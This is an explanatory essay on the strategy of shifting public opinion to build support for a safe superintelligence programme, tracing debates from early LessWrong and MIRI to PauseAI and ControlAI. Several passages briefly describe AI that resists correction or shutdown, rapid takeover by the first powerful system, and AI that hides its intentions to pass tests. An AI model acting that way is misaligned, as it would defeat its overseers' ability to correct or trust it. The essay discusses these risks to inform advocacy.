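# Changing public opinion to prepare support for a safe superintelligence project

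## What is the strategy, and what has to happen for it to work?

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, though several of the largest AI companies are trying to. The main worry is control, because a system that can out-plan its makers and pursues goals they did not intend would be very hard to correct or switch off. In the worst case, it could kill everyone.

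Friendly AI is an early name for the alternative, a very capable AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem at length. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats it as an engineering question and sets out the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Researchers dropped the term in favour of "AI alignment" from around 2015, according to the reference entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

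A safety programme is a large, organised effort to make superintelligence safe, or to build a safe one. It needs people, computers and time, so somebody has to pay for it. A company, a government or several governments together could run it. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted plans of this kind by how many people have to cooperate. A small group with enough talent and money can carry out a local strategy alone, whereas a majoritarian strategy works only if most of the relevant people go along with it.

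Some advocates concluded that public opinion has to change first. They argue that if attitudes shift now, a safety programme can win money and political backing later. The plan has no settled name, but it can be called an "opinion-first strategy". It requires millions of people to change their views, though the work itself may then be done by a few thousand engineers.

### The five steps

Supporters usually state the plan briefly. In a 2009 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, one participant wrote it as a chain with two arrows, starting at public opinion and ending at solutions. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its *Theory of Change* goes from public awareness to public support, then to a feeling of responsibility among politicians, and finally to a treaty. Short versions like these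 leave out some of the points where the plan can fail. The full plan has five steps.

1. A message about superintelligence reaches a large number of people.
2. Their views change, and stay changed.
3. The issue becomes salient enough to affect what officials do.
4. Officials grant money or authority.
5. The resulting programme aims at safety, and succeeds before someone else builds an unsafe system.

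Even the first step, making the public aware of the risk, is harder than it sounds. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* predicts that awareness among ordinary people would put real pressure on the US government, but its author admits to having no solid roadmap for creating that awareness. The campaign group ControlAI does have one, and its Direct Institutional Plan is a programme for telling lawmakers and the public about extinction risk. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the plan's originator, describes a pipeline of attention, information, persuasion and action. It argues that persuasion is the easy part, because people already care about staying alive, and that the work gets stuck at the other three stages. One reader objected that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that a law that stops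 companies from making a great deal of money needs legislators who accept the whole worldview behind it.

What people take from a message also depends on its framing, meaning the aspect of an issue it puts first. The same listener may end up wanting quite different policies depending on whether a campaigner opens with extinction, jobs or the power of a few corporations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends leading with everyday harms. Its survey data from five countries pointed to two especially receptive groups, labelled Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, and the paper predicts that mobilisation around these harms will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. That may well be right for regulation, but building support for a safety programme takes a further step, because someone who fears for their job has not yet formed a view about superintelligence.

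The change in opinion then has to last, because legislatures can spend years on a large programme. A person who tells a pollster that AI frightens them may be reacting to that week's news. *One Year of PauseAI UK* describes the British group's purpose as turning scattered public concern into a focused political force and keeping up the pressure "long enough to matter".

The third step concerns salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes and actions, as distinct from what they tell a pollster about it. Someone can sincerely want strict control of AI and still vote on rent and hospital waiting times. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes illustrate the effect on officials with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. She hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and more or less believes it, but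 does nothing, because her constituents do not write to her about AI and acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting. In a similar real case, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's conference in Brussels and asked for more public support. Fournes runs PauseAI and the essay is an appeal for funds, so he and da Rui have an interest in concluding that what is missing is the work their own organisation does.

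Political scientists describe a similar gap on other issues. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), point to gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States. Polls show majorities in favour of both, but small groups of highly motivated voters keep blocking them. Members of such a group, called an issue public, turn out to vote, give money, write letters and choose candidates based on that one issue. This suggests that the third step of the opinion-first strategy may not require a majority. A modest number of voters who put AI first could have more influence than a large majority who are mildly worried. Salience, or how much people care about an issue, is hard to measure. The usual survey question asks for the "most important problem" facing the country, and the answers also reflect how badly people think things are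 going on that issue.

The fourth step depends on what officials dare to do. The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can openly support without opponents dismissing them as extreme. The Mackinac Center, the Michigan think tank where the idea originated, says politicians stay within the window to avoid jeopardising their re-election, whatever they privately prefer. Its example is charter schools, which it called for in 1988. Michigan passed a law allowing them in 1993, and the legislature voted in 2011 to phase out the cap on their number. This is the centre's own account of a cause it championed. It shows that the laws came after the advocacy, but not that the advocacy produced them.

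ControlAI's originator thinks that AI safety groups have worried too much about the Overton window. Experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction and superintelligence, yet 112 UK lawmakers backed the group's campaign in little more than a year. A commenter on the essay counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among these backers, looked up five of them, and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. The signatures are decent evidence that politicians were more open to the subject than the experts thought, but they are poor evidence that the signatories treat it as a priority.

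Officials also listen to one another and to people they regard as authorities. Elite opinion means the views of officials, scientists, executives and journalists. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety field long tried mainly to influence these elites, through closed-door meetings, money and long blog posts. PauseAI's leaders treat elite consensus and a public mandate as separate conditions for a pause. They try to build the public mandate and leave elite consensus mostly to policy organisations and credible experts.

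The fifth step requires the programme to work effectively on safety and to finish before its competitors. A government alarmed about superintelligence might instead spend the money on building it first, or on ineffective gestures. Even a programme with the right aim might finish second. Restraining competitors would give the programme more time, which is one reason campaigns for a pause and hopes for a safety programme so often appear together.

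### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and their only use is to show how a chain of this length behaves.

Suppose each step has a 60% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is then 0.6^5, or about 8%, even though each step is more likely than not. Raising one step to 90% would increase that chance to 0.6^4 × 0.9, or about 12%.

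Improving any step by the same proportion has the same effect on the total. Raising a step from 60% to 90% multiplies the total by one and a half, while raising one from 10% to 20% doubles it. Effort therefore tends to help most at the weakest step, if the steps are about equally hard to improve, but campaigners disagree about which step is weakest. PauseAI holds that most people already want AI to slow down and that public support is not what is missing. ControlAI's originator believes that most people and most policymakers have not yet heard of the problem.

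The campaign would account for only part of the 8%. Some people would hear about superintelligence anyway, from films, news reports or an accident, and some officials would respond. If each of the first three steps has a 50% chance without the campaign, and each of the last two still has a 60% chance, the chain would succeed 4.5% of the time. The campaign would then add about 3.3 percentage points.

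| Illustrative case | Chance at steps 1 to 5 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, all steps equal | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 7.8% |
| Campaign, one step improved | 60%, 60%, 90%, 60%, 60% | 11.7% |
| No campaign | 50%, 50%, 50%, 60%, 60% | 4.5% |
| Campaign that speeds up a race | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 30% | 3.9% |

The last row covers the possibility that the difference is negative. The field initially preferred to keep quiet partly because it feared that public and political attention would set off a race towards superintelligence, as Transformer explains. If publicity has that effect and halves the chance of the fifth step, the world ends up slightly worse off than it would have been without the campaign, even though the campaign meets all its goals.

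The steps are not independent, since a frightening accident could make people listen, keep them worried and move officials all at once. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. Someone who estimates each step without assuming that will probably get a total that is too low.

### Where the steps come apart

The chain is only one route to a safety programme. Public opinion can also change without a campaign. Kustov and Dennison note that covid-19 became the top concern of voters worldwide once it was spreading rapidly, regardless of what their leaders were doing about it, and that economic worries rose again as the crisis faded. The research they review for Good Authority is mixed on whether deliberate messaging changes an issue's salience. Some of it suggests that politicians do better by using attention an issue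 already has than by trying to create it.

PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, have built their plan around a triggering event that they expect will briefly make far more politically possible, and they want an organised movement in place beforehand. If they are right, the event might accomplish most of the second step, and the campaign would contribute in the third and fourth by turning alarm into letters, votes and specific demands. But nobody can check how well this preparation works until the event happens.

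Governments can also act without the public. The United States developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most Americans learned of the Manhattan Project only after it had succeeded. A state that saw superintelligence as a strategic weapon could likewise skip the first three steps, and it would then face no public pressure to put safety first.

Other routes rely less on public support. Work inside governments and think tanks has brought tangible results without a mass following, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* PauseAI itself suggests a shortcut to restraint through the supply chain, because so few companies design and make advanced AI chips, or the machines that print them, that a halt at one of them could stall the industry. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that international moratoria such as the one on human cloning came about without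 a strong political constituency. They answer that companies and governments have much stronger incentives to press on with AI, so a constituency is necessary this time. This argument is reasonable, though one precedent cannot settle it either way.

### What the public might have to agree to

People who say they want "support for AI safety" may be asking the public for very different things: money for research, backing for restrictions on companies, or consent to building a superintelligence.

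Funding is the kind of support that requires the least from the public. Taxpayers have to tolerate the spending, but they don't have to understand the research or change their vote because of it. Low public attention may even help, since a modest sum can pass quietly if nobody objects. A very large programme would need more public support because it competes with hospitals and defence. In either case, the public can't easily check that the money goes to safety rather than simply producing more capable systems.

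Restraint requires people to give up or postpone products they might enjoy, and to accept that firms in their own country may earn less. They also have to keep supporting it while a rich industry lobbies against it. PauseAI's version is a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", which also requires voters in each country to believe that the other countries will comply.

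Consent to building a superintelligence is much more to ask of the public. People who give it accept that an organisation will build a machine that humans may be unable to overrule, and they trust that organisation's judgement that the machine is safe, knowing that a mistake could be permanent. Such consent can't be inferred from a willingness to pay for research, and still less from a wish to slow companies down. A successful campaign for restraint could even make consent harder to obtain, because people who have come to believe that superintelligence might kill them have a good reason to refuse every form of it, including the safe one that the Friendly AI advocates hoped to build.

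A campaign's wording can leave open whether it wants a temporary or a permanent ban. Da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control. A supporter who has "until" in mind may later welcome a safety programme that builds such a system, while one who has "unless" in mind may have signed up for a permanent ban.

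## What did the early Friendly AI advocates say about public opinion?

Most early advocates of Friendly AI put research ahead of public opinion. Many of them worked at or around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues describe its activities as research, education and conferences. On LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, a few members argued for persuading the public instead. The replies raised several objections that campaigners still hear.

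### Why a small team looked easier than a movement

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky says he could find no major works on the subject to cite. A movement would therefore have had to start from almost nothing.

Besides local and majoritarian strategies, he describes unanimous ones, which fail if even one person or small group refuses to go along. He regards these as impossible. The classification matters for public opinion because, under it, building a safe AI and restraining dangerous ones are very different tasks.

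| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | What Yudkowsky places here | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A small group with enough talent and money | Speeding up a desirable technology | Usually the most plausible |
| Majoritarian | Most of the relevant people | Slowing down a dangerous technology | Sometimes workable, given decades |
| Unanimous | Everyone | Halting or giving up a technology | Impossible |

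Yudkowsky writes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but "vastly easier" than achieving a global political change. He says a movement needs luck, a public that is already willing to listen, and decades to grow from its first members into a force that can beat its opponents. He tells anyone who won't devote their entire life to it not to bother. He also warns against taking comfort from history, because history books mostly cover the movements that had an impact, not the far larger number that had none.

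Yudkowsky compares what it takes to start a research project with what it takes to win a political fight. A team that already had funding could skip the first four steps of the opinion-first strategy, but it would still face the fifth, the technical challenge, which Yudkowsky himself calls extremely difficult. His argument shows that a small team can start work sooner, but not that it is more likely to succeed.

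He does describe a world in which a majoritarian plan would make sense. In that world, no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and if most AIs are friendly, the rest do only limited harm. He compares it to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who didn't could not destroy everything. Most researchers would want their AIs to be friendly and would copy each other's successes. Laws could require them to report publicly how they planned to keep an AI friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but the world would survive them.

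Yudkowsky doubted that the real world is like this. An AI that can improve itself might pass some critical threshold and become far more intelligent in a short time. In one scenario, which he admits is speculation, it then needs about a week to gain the means to reshape the physical world on a large scale. The first AI to get there determines the outcome for everyone, which he calls a first-mover effect. A team would have to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first try and before anyone with lower standards got there. Public support would matter little at that point, because no legislature can react within a week.

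He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable course, though he conceded that he couldn't calculate this precisely. He also argued that preparing for a jump was safer. If no jump came, advocates should be able to switch to making most AIs friendly, and their technical work would still be useful. A plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if a jump came. The technical work would carry over, but the switch looks harder than he suggests. He himself said a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who wait to find out how fast AI develops may not have enough time left to build a movement.

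### A proposal to copy the environmentalists

On 22 May 2009, a LessWrong member with the username Roko posted *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, asking how advocates could efficiently change the opinion of millions of people. A new website, *Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet*, prompted the post. Michael Anissimov was publishing essays about Friendly AI there to coincide with that year's Terminator film. Skynet is the AI in the films that tries to wipe out humanity. The discussion of Roko's post produced the chain from public opinion to solutions.

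Roko had talked to many clever people about Friendly AI, and almost all of them found some reason to do nothing. He suspected that most people make decisions by copying everyone else rather than analysing the question themselves. His main example was environmentalism. People he knew were enthusiastic about recycling food containers and unplugging phone chargers, which use trivial amounts of power. Roko doubted that they had followed an argument about carbon dioxide emissions per head. He thought they had picked up "socially accepted factoids" from the general climate of opinion and from outlets such as the BBC's news website. He concluded that anyone who wanted to change the world should study how opinion shifts, and the history of environmentalism in particular.

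Roko's evidence was mostly his own acquaintances. A commenter called jimmy added two stories that fit Roko's. His roommate agreed that AI was a big danger but never connected this with how he spent his time on charity. A friend was terrified, then decided that he was so unlikely to make a difference that he would rather forget he had heard about it. Jimmy thought many more people would donate if others criticized them as much for ignoring Friendly AI as for not recycling. A norm like that could spread even if nobody understood superintelligence.

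The top-rated comment, by mattnewport, used the environmental example to argue against Roko. He wrote that widespread concern about the environment had mainly led people to unplug chargers and wash containers, and had done little about emissions or the destruction of rainforests. He saw no reason to expect that widespread concern about Friendly AI would help anyone develop one. He couldn't think of anything useful for an average person to do apart from donating to the Singularity Institute, and he thought useless or counterproductive responses were fairly likely.

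Roko replied that public concern had also moved governments. He cited the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, along with plans for a hydroelectric project on the Severn estuary, a decision to build new nuclear plants and a push for research into clean energy. These examples support the first arrow in his chain, from public opinion to research and policy planning. They are little evidence for the second, because none had yet solved anything. Elsewhere in the thread, Roko pointed out that carbon dioxide was still building up in the atmosphere at an increasing rate. He meant this as encouragement, since people kept supporting climate action even though it wasn't yet working. It also fits mattnewport's worry that a cause can be popular for years without achieving its aim.

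Douglas_Knight offered a more hopeful comparison, with road safety. The rate of deaths on American roads had fallen dramatically over 50 years, seemingly because government campaigns for seat belts and against drunk driving had changed what people found socially acceptable. But those campaigns spoke directly to the drivers whose behaviour had to change. Very few people build advanced AI, so a public campaign about superintelligence has to reach them indirectly, through governments, investors or customers.

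Another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, thought the people who needed to take Friendly AI seriously were AI researchers, not the public. He said there were thousands of them at most and assumed they had all heard of the issue. Roko replied that almost nobody in his own AI research department had. He added that researchers also need funding, so the people who control it have to think the work is important, and that the public has to understand because it elects the politicians.

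That reply is an early statement of the opinion-first strategy. Roko wanted voters to make it possible to fund Friendly AI research, but he didn't ask them to stop anyone from building AI. His last step is the weakest, because governments pay for a lot of research that most voters have never heard of.

According to derekz, the problem was the argument itself. He wrote that everybody already knew AI might kill us, just as they knew a meteor might, and that decades of films and novels had repeated the idea. He thought advocates still lacked a credible case that the danger was both probable and near. He asked them to give an estimate, such as a 1% chance in the next 20 years, and explain how they reached it. He was sympathetic and had donated to the institute, but he said the unexplained leap from "might" to "probably soon" was why observers compared believers to a religious cult.

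Vladimir_Nesov replied that with stakes this high, even a small but real probability should be enough. Another reader pointed out that refusing to develop AI could also put humanity's survival at risk, by leaving people less able to deal with other threats. Roko's answer addressed how quickly a transition to superintelligence might go once it had started, but not how likely it was. Nesov's reasoning may satisfy someone choosing a charity, but a government deciding between AI safety and a new hospital would want an estimate of the probability.

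Roko thought the association with the Terminator films was probably unhelpful but worth it for the publicity. According to steven0461, once a real possibility has a famous fictional counterpart, anyone who raises it looks like a fan who has mistaken the story for reality. William said people were already afraid of AI, "for no good reason". If steven0461 and William were both right, more publicity could make people more afraid of AI and still make it harder for advocates to get a serious hearing.

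### Persuasion by "dark arts"

Roko believed that people mostly follow social norms. If he was right, a good argument may not be the best way to reach them. Commenters on his post used the term "dark arts" for highly non-rational methods of persuasion. Nesov thought that argument would convince only smart people who let their reason reshape their attitudes. For everyone else, he wrote, social norms and dark arts were the only option.

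derekz, letting his imagination run free as he put it, pictured a stage show in which a real robot does something shocking, such as nailing a human accomplice to a cross. Roko said he wouldn't rule out dark arts, and guessed that the latest military robots might be frightening enough for such a demonstration in perhaps ten years. He drew the line at telling a direct lie. He also remarked that the people whom a gory show would persuade weren't clever enough to research the subject online. Nesov saw the risk that someone open to this kind of persuasion can end up believing many false things, but he thought it did good if it moved them closer to the truth.

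jimmy was more cautious. Publicity might help, he wrote, but if people came to associate the cause with "nut jobs", the rational people it needed might never look at it.

Ethics aside, dark arts probably would not have produced the support Roko wanted. Someone frightened by a robot has a reason to oppose robots, but no particular reason to pay for a friendly one. They have also learned nothing that would help them tell a safe project from a dangerous one, so a company with a charming robot could win them back.

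### Government support without public alarm

McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, also supported Roko's goal of public funding. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he proposed that the United States support civilian research into friendly AI instead of prohibiting or heavily regulating AI. He was responding to recent newspaper coverage of machines that might outsmart people and of computer-driven warfare. He expected the fears behind these articles to produce demands for regulation, and he considered both fears overblown.

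McGinnis argued that regulation would fail because AI gives states a military advantage, and a country that held back would empower "the worst nations on earth". Even within one country, the authorities would struggle to stop individuals from doing research. He thought government support would instead give researchers in the most technologically advanced nation an incentive to make AI friendly, and a friendly AI might help prevent less friendly ones from emerging. He also hoped that AI would help governments analyse the risks and benefits of other new technologies in time to act on them. To show that the idea was realistic, he recalled that a single government programme had turned travel to the Moon from science fiction into history.

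McGinnis worried that public fear based on false perceptions of risk would delay or prevent useful inventions, and he hoped that better analysis would calm people down. He and Roko both wanted governments to fund friendly AI. Roko expected public concern to help secure that funding, but McGinnis thought it would lead to a ban.

McGinnis's reassurance is weak because he traces the existential fear to the mistaken idea that a powerful AI must share human malevolence. Yudkowsky had described a different danger, an AI that neither hates nor loves people but has another use for their atoms. McGinnis's definition of friendly AI partly covers this danger, since it requires an AI to do no harm through either malevolence or stupidity.

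A reader raised government funding again in 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Singularity Institute, was publishing a series of posts on what donations could buy. He complained that nobody was talking enough about the obvious need for large government grants. He wanted a political action committee (in the United States, an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections) to direct the money, so that bureaucrats wouldn't decide on their own. The objections were practical. One was that the institute's managers would struggle to absorb more than about twice their existing budget, and another was that government money can come with onerous disclosure rules. If the first objection was right, the institute couldn't have spent a large grant well, so a lack of public support wasn't yet what held it back.

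Some advocates thought that the public would never agree at all. *Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 LessWrong post, considered outreach harmless for the time being. Most people still saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, as science fiction, so those who rejected the idea did nothing to oppose it, and those who accepted it might join the cause. The post predicted that apathy would turn into hostility, and perhaps violence, as robots became common. It noted that around 40% of Americans believed in creationism, and argued that a majority of the world's population was even less likely to vote for a machine "trillions of times smarter" than themselves.

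The author therefore favoured a semi-covert international project, loosely modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, which would pretend that its AI was only about as capable as a human. One reply argued that secrecy would make the AI itself more dangerous. Fewer people would check the code for mistakes, and cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure for this reason. Secret teams also couldn't warn each other about designs that only seem safe. And if the public even suspected that a project had lied about its aims, people would stop trusting its other claims. The author accepted these drawbacks and added that a leak would cause a fatal backlash, but still saw no honest way to get consent.

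This pessimism was about consent to building an AGI, whereas Roko had only wanted money for research. It was also based on the assumption that opinion was more or less fixed. One commenter instead took the creationism figures as evidence that people will believe almost anything if somebody offers them a plausible benefit and persists long enough.

### Persuading the researchers

Muehlhauser wanted to reach a much smaller audience, the people most likely to build AGI. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), which he posted under the name lukeprog, he wrote that the institute was studying scientists who had given up dangerous research or turned to activism. It hoped to learn what changes such people's minds. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war, and Paul Berg took part in a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA while its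 dangers were still unknown. Muehlhauser planned to reach highly competent researchers, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, through private conversations, introductory papers, short primers and a scholarly wiki.

ChrisHallquist supported the plan because he thought Google was much more likely than the institute to develop powerful AI. If so, a few converts in the right company could achieve more than many sympathetic voters, but only if they acted. Muehlhauser had described one senior Google researcher as safety-conscious and a supporter of the institute. A commenter asked whether the researcher had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous. Another said the researcher had told him in January that he was merely aware of the institute. Roko had likewise complained that clever people he knew agreed but didn't act.

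The commenter timtyler didn't expect AI developers to listen to a rival that was urging them to slow down. He argued that organisations are more likely to take advice from their customers, so trying to change public opinion directly was the more obvious approach. CWG asked whether hostile public opinion would do much more than drive research underground or make researchers more guarded. Neither had evidence, and CWG said the question was a genuine one.

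Approaching experts could also backfire. The commenter private_messaging thought the institute could do the most harm with this audience, because competent researchers notice when somebody uses technical ideas without understanding them, and would then link safety with crankery. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) had earlier criticised the institute, but its author added in 2014 that the post was based on a somewhat unrepresentative picture and that the criticisms no longer applied.

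Strategists in this circle paid the public little attention, even in their lists of open problems. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists 25 questions about strategy, including how to attract funding, how to deal with governments and companies, and whether it was safe to discuss government intervention. None is about what voters think, and the closest is about raising the "sanity waterline", LessWrong's phrase for the general standard of clear thinking.

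### The argument over pamphlets

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI, and *MIRI strategy*, another LessWrong post, urged it to make mass persuasion its top priority. The post described two ways to ensure that the first AGI was friendly. MIRI could build it before anyone else, which would be hard for such a small organisation, or it could convince large numbers of people that an unfriendly AI was a serious danger.

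The post gives four reasons for choosing persuasion. More concern would probably bring in more donations. A good explanation could reach a million people, whereas a new mathematical result would add only one theorem. Partial success would still be useful, because each additional person who understands the danger helps a little, while a mathematical advance that brought AI closer might do harm. And persuading people is far easier than creating an AI, since the author was convinced after only about 20 minutes of conversation. The post proposes that MIRI write a plain explanation, test versions of it on readers outside LessWrong, revise it until it stops improving, and then spread it as widely as possible.

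Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission, because its ideas are too unfamiliar and its effects too remote. He guessed that a charity might need to distribute 1,000 pamphlets about wells to move five people to useful action, but 100,000 about self-improving AI. He had some experience to go on, since MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing".

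In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky also appealed directly to people about AI. This mostly attracted people interested in future technology, and apart from a few good ones, their responses to his basic arguments were more or less random. He then wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, and a Harry Potter novel about a scientifically minded Harry. In Muehlhauser's experience, readers who came to MIRI through these were much more likely to do something useful, so he preferred to distribute the novel at leading universities and technology companies. He still made some direct appeals, including a recent 25-minute talk about AI at Facebook and two other companies, but didn't yet know how much good the talk would do.

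Several commenters objected that a failure around 2001 proved little about 2013, because the organisation had become more capable and AI was in the news more often. One unsuccessful pamphlet is also weak evidence about pamphlets in general. The author claimed to have found through testing that an intelligent person outside LessWrong can come to take the risk seriously in less than an hour. Asked what "seriously" meant, the author described someone who at first finds the idea ridiculous, then begins to accept the arguments and worry, and agrees to read more, which is a much smaller step than voting or writing to a legislator.

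Muehlhauser and the author also measured success differently. Muehlhauser was looking for the rare person who would donate, do research or otherwise become directly useful, and by that measure a pamphlet that reaches 20,000 people for one recruit is a poor investment. A political campaign would also want to know how many of the other 19,999 had become a little more willing to support a safety programme, which MIRI had no reason to measure. MIRI's experience was therefore good evidence against pamphlets as a recruiting tool, but weak evidence about public opinion.

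Other readers wanted MIRI to concentrate on elites. One argued that the idea had begun to enter the mainstream through a leading AI textbook and a popular book. The next step, in his or her view, was to win over senior academics so that younger researchers could work on the problem without ruining their careers. An AGI researcher wrote that he and many of his colleagues were paying attention but remained unconvinced. He wanted a proper technical argument before MIRI spent effort on a pamphlet or a video, since people like him were the ones who might build the dangerous system.

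### "Just go do it"

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained MIRI's plan to three sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem by itself and that he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI would first bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, then find the money to pay them. He wanted these people to do research and was much less concerned with influencing others.

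His plan depended on the view that the developers of AGI, whether or not they worked at MIRI, would need an extreme level of concern about safety from the start, because he knew of no technique for turning an arbitrary powerful system into a friendly one. He had little hope of approaching some AGI project 30 years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. If safety has to be part of the original design, alarming the public, or even the developers, at a late stage achieves very little.

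Muehlhauser had more varied reasons. He agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress. He also thought that only people trying to build a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build than an ordinary AGI. He believed that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that academics were more receptive to technical work. MIRI had worked on strategy and community-building for much of its history, he said, and could now leave these to other organisations.

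Steinhardt questioned whether safety had to be built in from the ground up. He said that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in an AI's development they can add their methods. If they insist on building safety in from the beginning, they have less technical work to do but need much more outreach, because they have to convince developers before the design is fixed. On this view, MIRI's demanding standard made persuasion more important, unless MIRI or a close ally built the AI itself. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if it contained parts, such as a vision system, that nobody fully understood.

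The preference for a small team therefore rested on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The first powerful AI had to be decisive, or the behaviour of later ones would matter too. A small group had to be able to solve the problem and either build the AI or supply the methods to a project that would use them. It also had to finish before larger, less careful competitors, which it had no way to slow down. If AI needed far more money and equipment than a charity could raise, the plan would depend on companies and governments after all, and on the people who can put pressure on them.

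Yudkowsky's assumption that society wouldn't respond is the hardest to assess, because MIRI never tested it on any scale. He had good grounds for pessimism in 2013, when few people outside the field took the danger seriously. But an organisation that doesn't ask the public for help because it expects none won't find out whether it was right. MIRI eventually changed course, and in MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser it said it planned to support others raising the alarm about superintelligence.

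## Why did advocates turn to the general public after 2022, and what do they ask it to support?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation, and advocates no longer had to start by convincing an audience that such a thing was possible. In 2013 Muehlhauser had rejected a pamphlet campaign because MIRI's ideas were too unfamiliar and their effects too remote. ChatGPT made the ideas more familiar, but it did less to make their effects seem close, because a chatbot that writes cover letters doesn't look life-threatening.

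Microsoft released Bing Chat early in 2023, and its aggressive replies to users set off a wave of alarmed press coverage. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes such scares as opportunities to persuade people, provided that advocates prepare for them. It gives two examples of sceptics whose views shifted. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, grew more worried after watching OpenAI and Microsoft deploy theirs in a hurry and push Google to follow. Russ Roberts, a podcast host with an older and more conservative audience, seemed largely won over by a guest who explained the risk calmly. Two examples from podcasts are thin evidence, and the essay acknowledges that it draws on no systematic review.

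One advocate would have preferred to leave AI safety to experts, but thought the public would now form beliefs about it whatever advocates did. Those beliefs weren't yet strong or partisan. The advocate feared they soon might be, because about half the public had become more sceptical of man-made climate change even as the scientific evidence for it grew.

The old alternative, in which a small charity would build a safe superintelligence before anyone else, had also lost much of its appeal. The most capable systems now came from companies that could spend billions of dollars, and a small charity could hardly expect to outpace them.

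### What public support was supposed to make possible

Some advocates wanted to reach the public even before ChatGPT. In 2022 they argued that very rich companies would resist large reforms, and that a few thousand worried people could not overcome that resistance. They thought public backing would give politicians a reason to push a policy through anyway, and that it might matter most if a drastic measure became necessary at short notice.

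Advocates turned to the public before they had a list of good policies to promote. They expected enthusiasm for AI to spread with image generators such as DALL-E 2, and they thought it was easier to give someone a first opinion than to change an existing one. As precedents they named genetically modified crops and nuclear power, where public concern had led to bans and shutdowns even though experts disagreed with the public and large profits were at stake. In both cases the public stopped a technology rather than paying for a safer version of it.

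These advocates also saw that a company might promote a "safety policy" that reassured people without reducing the danger, and that the public might support it. They suggested that a board of respected experts publicly rate each policy. That could help only if voters trusted the board, so the strategy would still depend on elite opinion.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the outsiders who had questioned MIRI in 2013, wrote about the subject in January 2023 in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. People have to believe that AI will be very powerful before they will care about the danger, but he worried that some would stop there, because AI's power is easier to grasp than why it might be hard to control. They may then conclude that their own country should build it first. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, as opposed to the "caution" frame, in which a race could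 end badly for everyone. He says he has seen people make this mistake several times, and he worries most about national security officials.

Suppose a campaign convinces 80 of 100 listeners that AI will be powerful, but only 30 of those 80 also accept that it could turn on whoever builds it. The campaign has then given 30 people a reason for caution and 50 a reason to race to build it.

Karnofsky therefore wanted people to spread more specific ideas: that an AI could harm its own makers, that it could behave well in tests because it had learned to hide its intentions, so good results might not show much, and that a company should have to show that a system is safe before deploying it. He thought that if enough people believed this, companies would come under pressure to adopt safety standards. Some would commit voluntarily first, others would follow to avoid putting off employees and investors,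 and governments could eventually turn the standards into regulation and treaties.

He wanted listeners to be able to "maintain a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth", and he preferred repeated conversations to viral posts. He thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good. His approach might change the culture of the AI industry, but it suits a network of friends and colleagues better than an electorate, because few voters will ever know enough to argue about deceptive test results.

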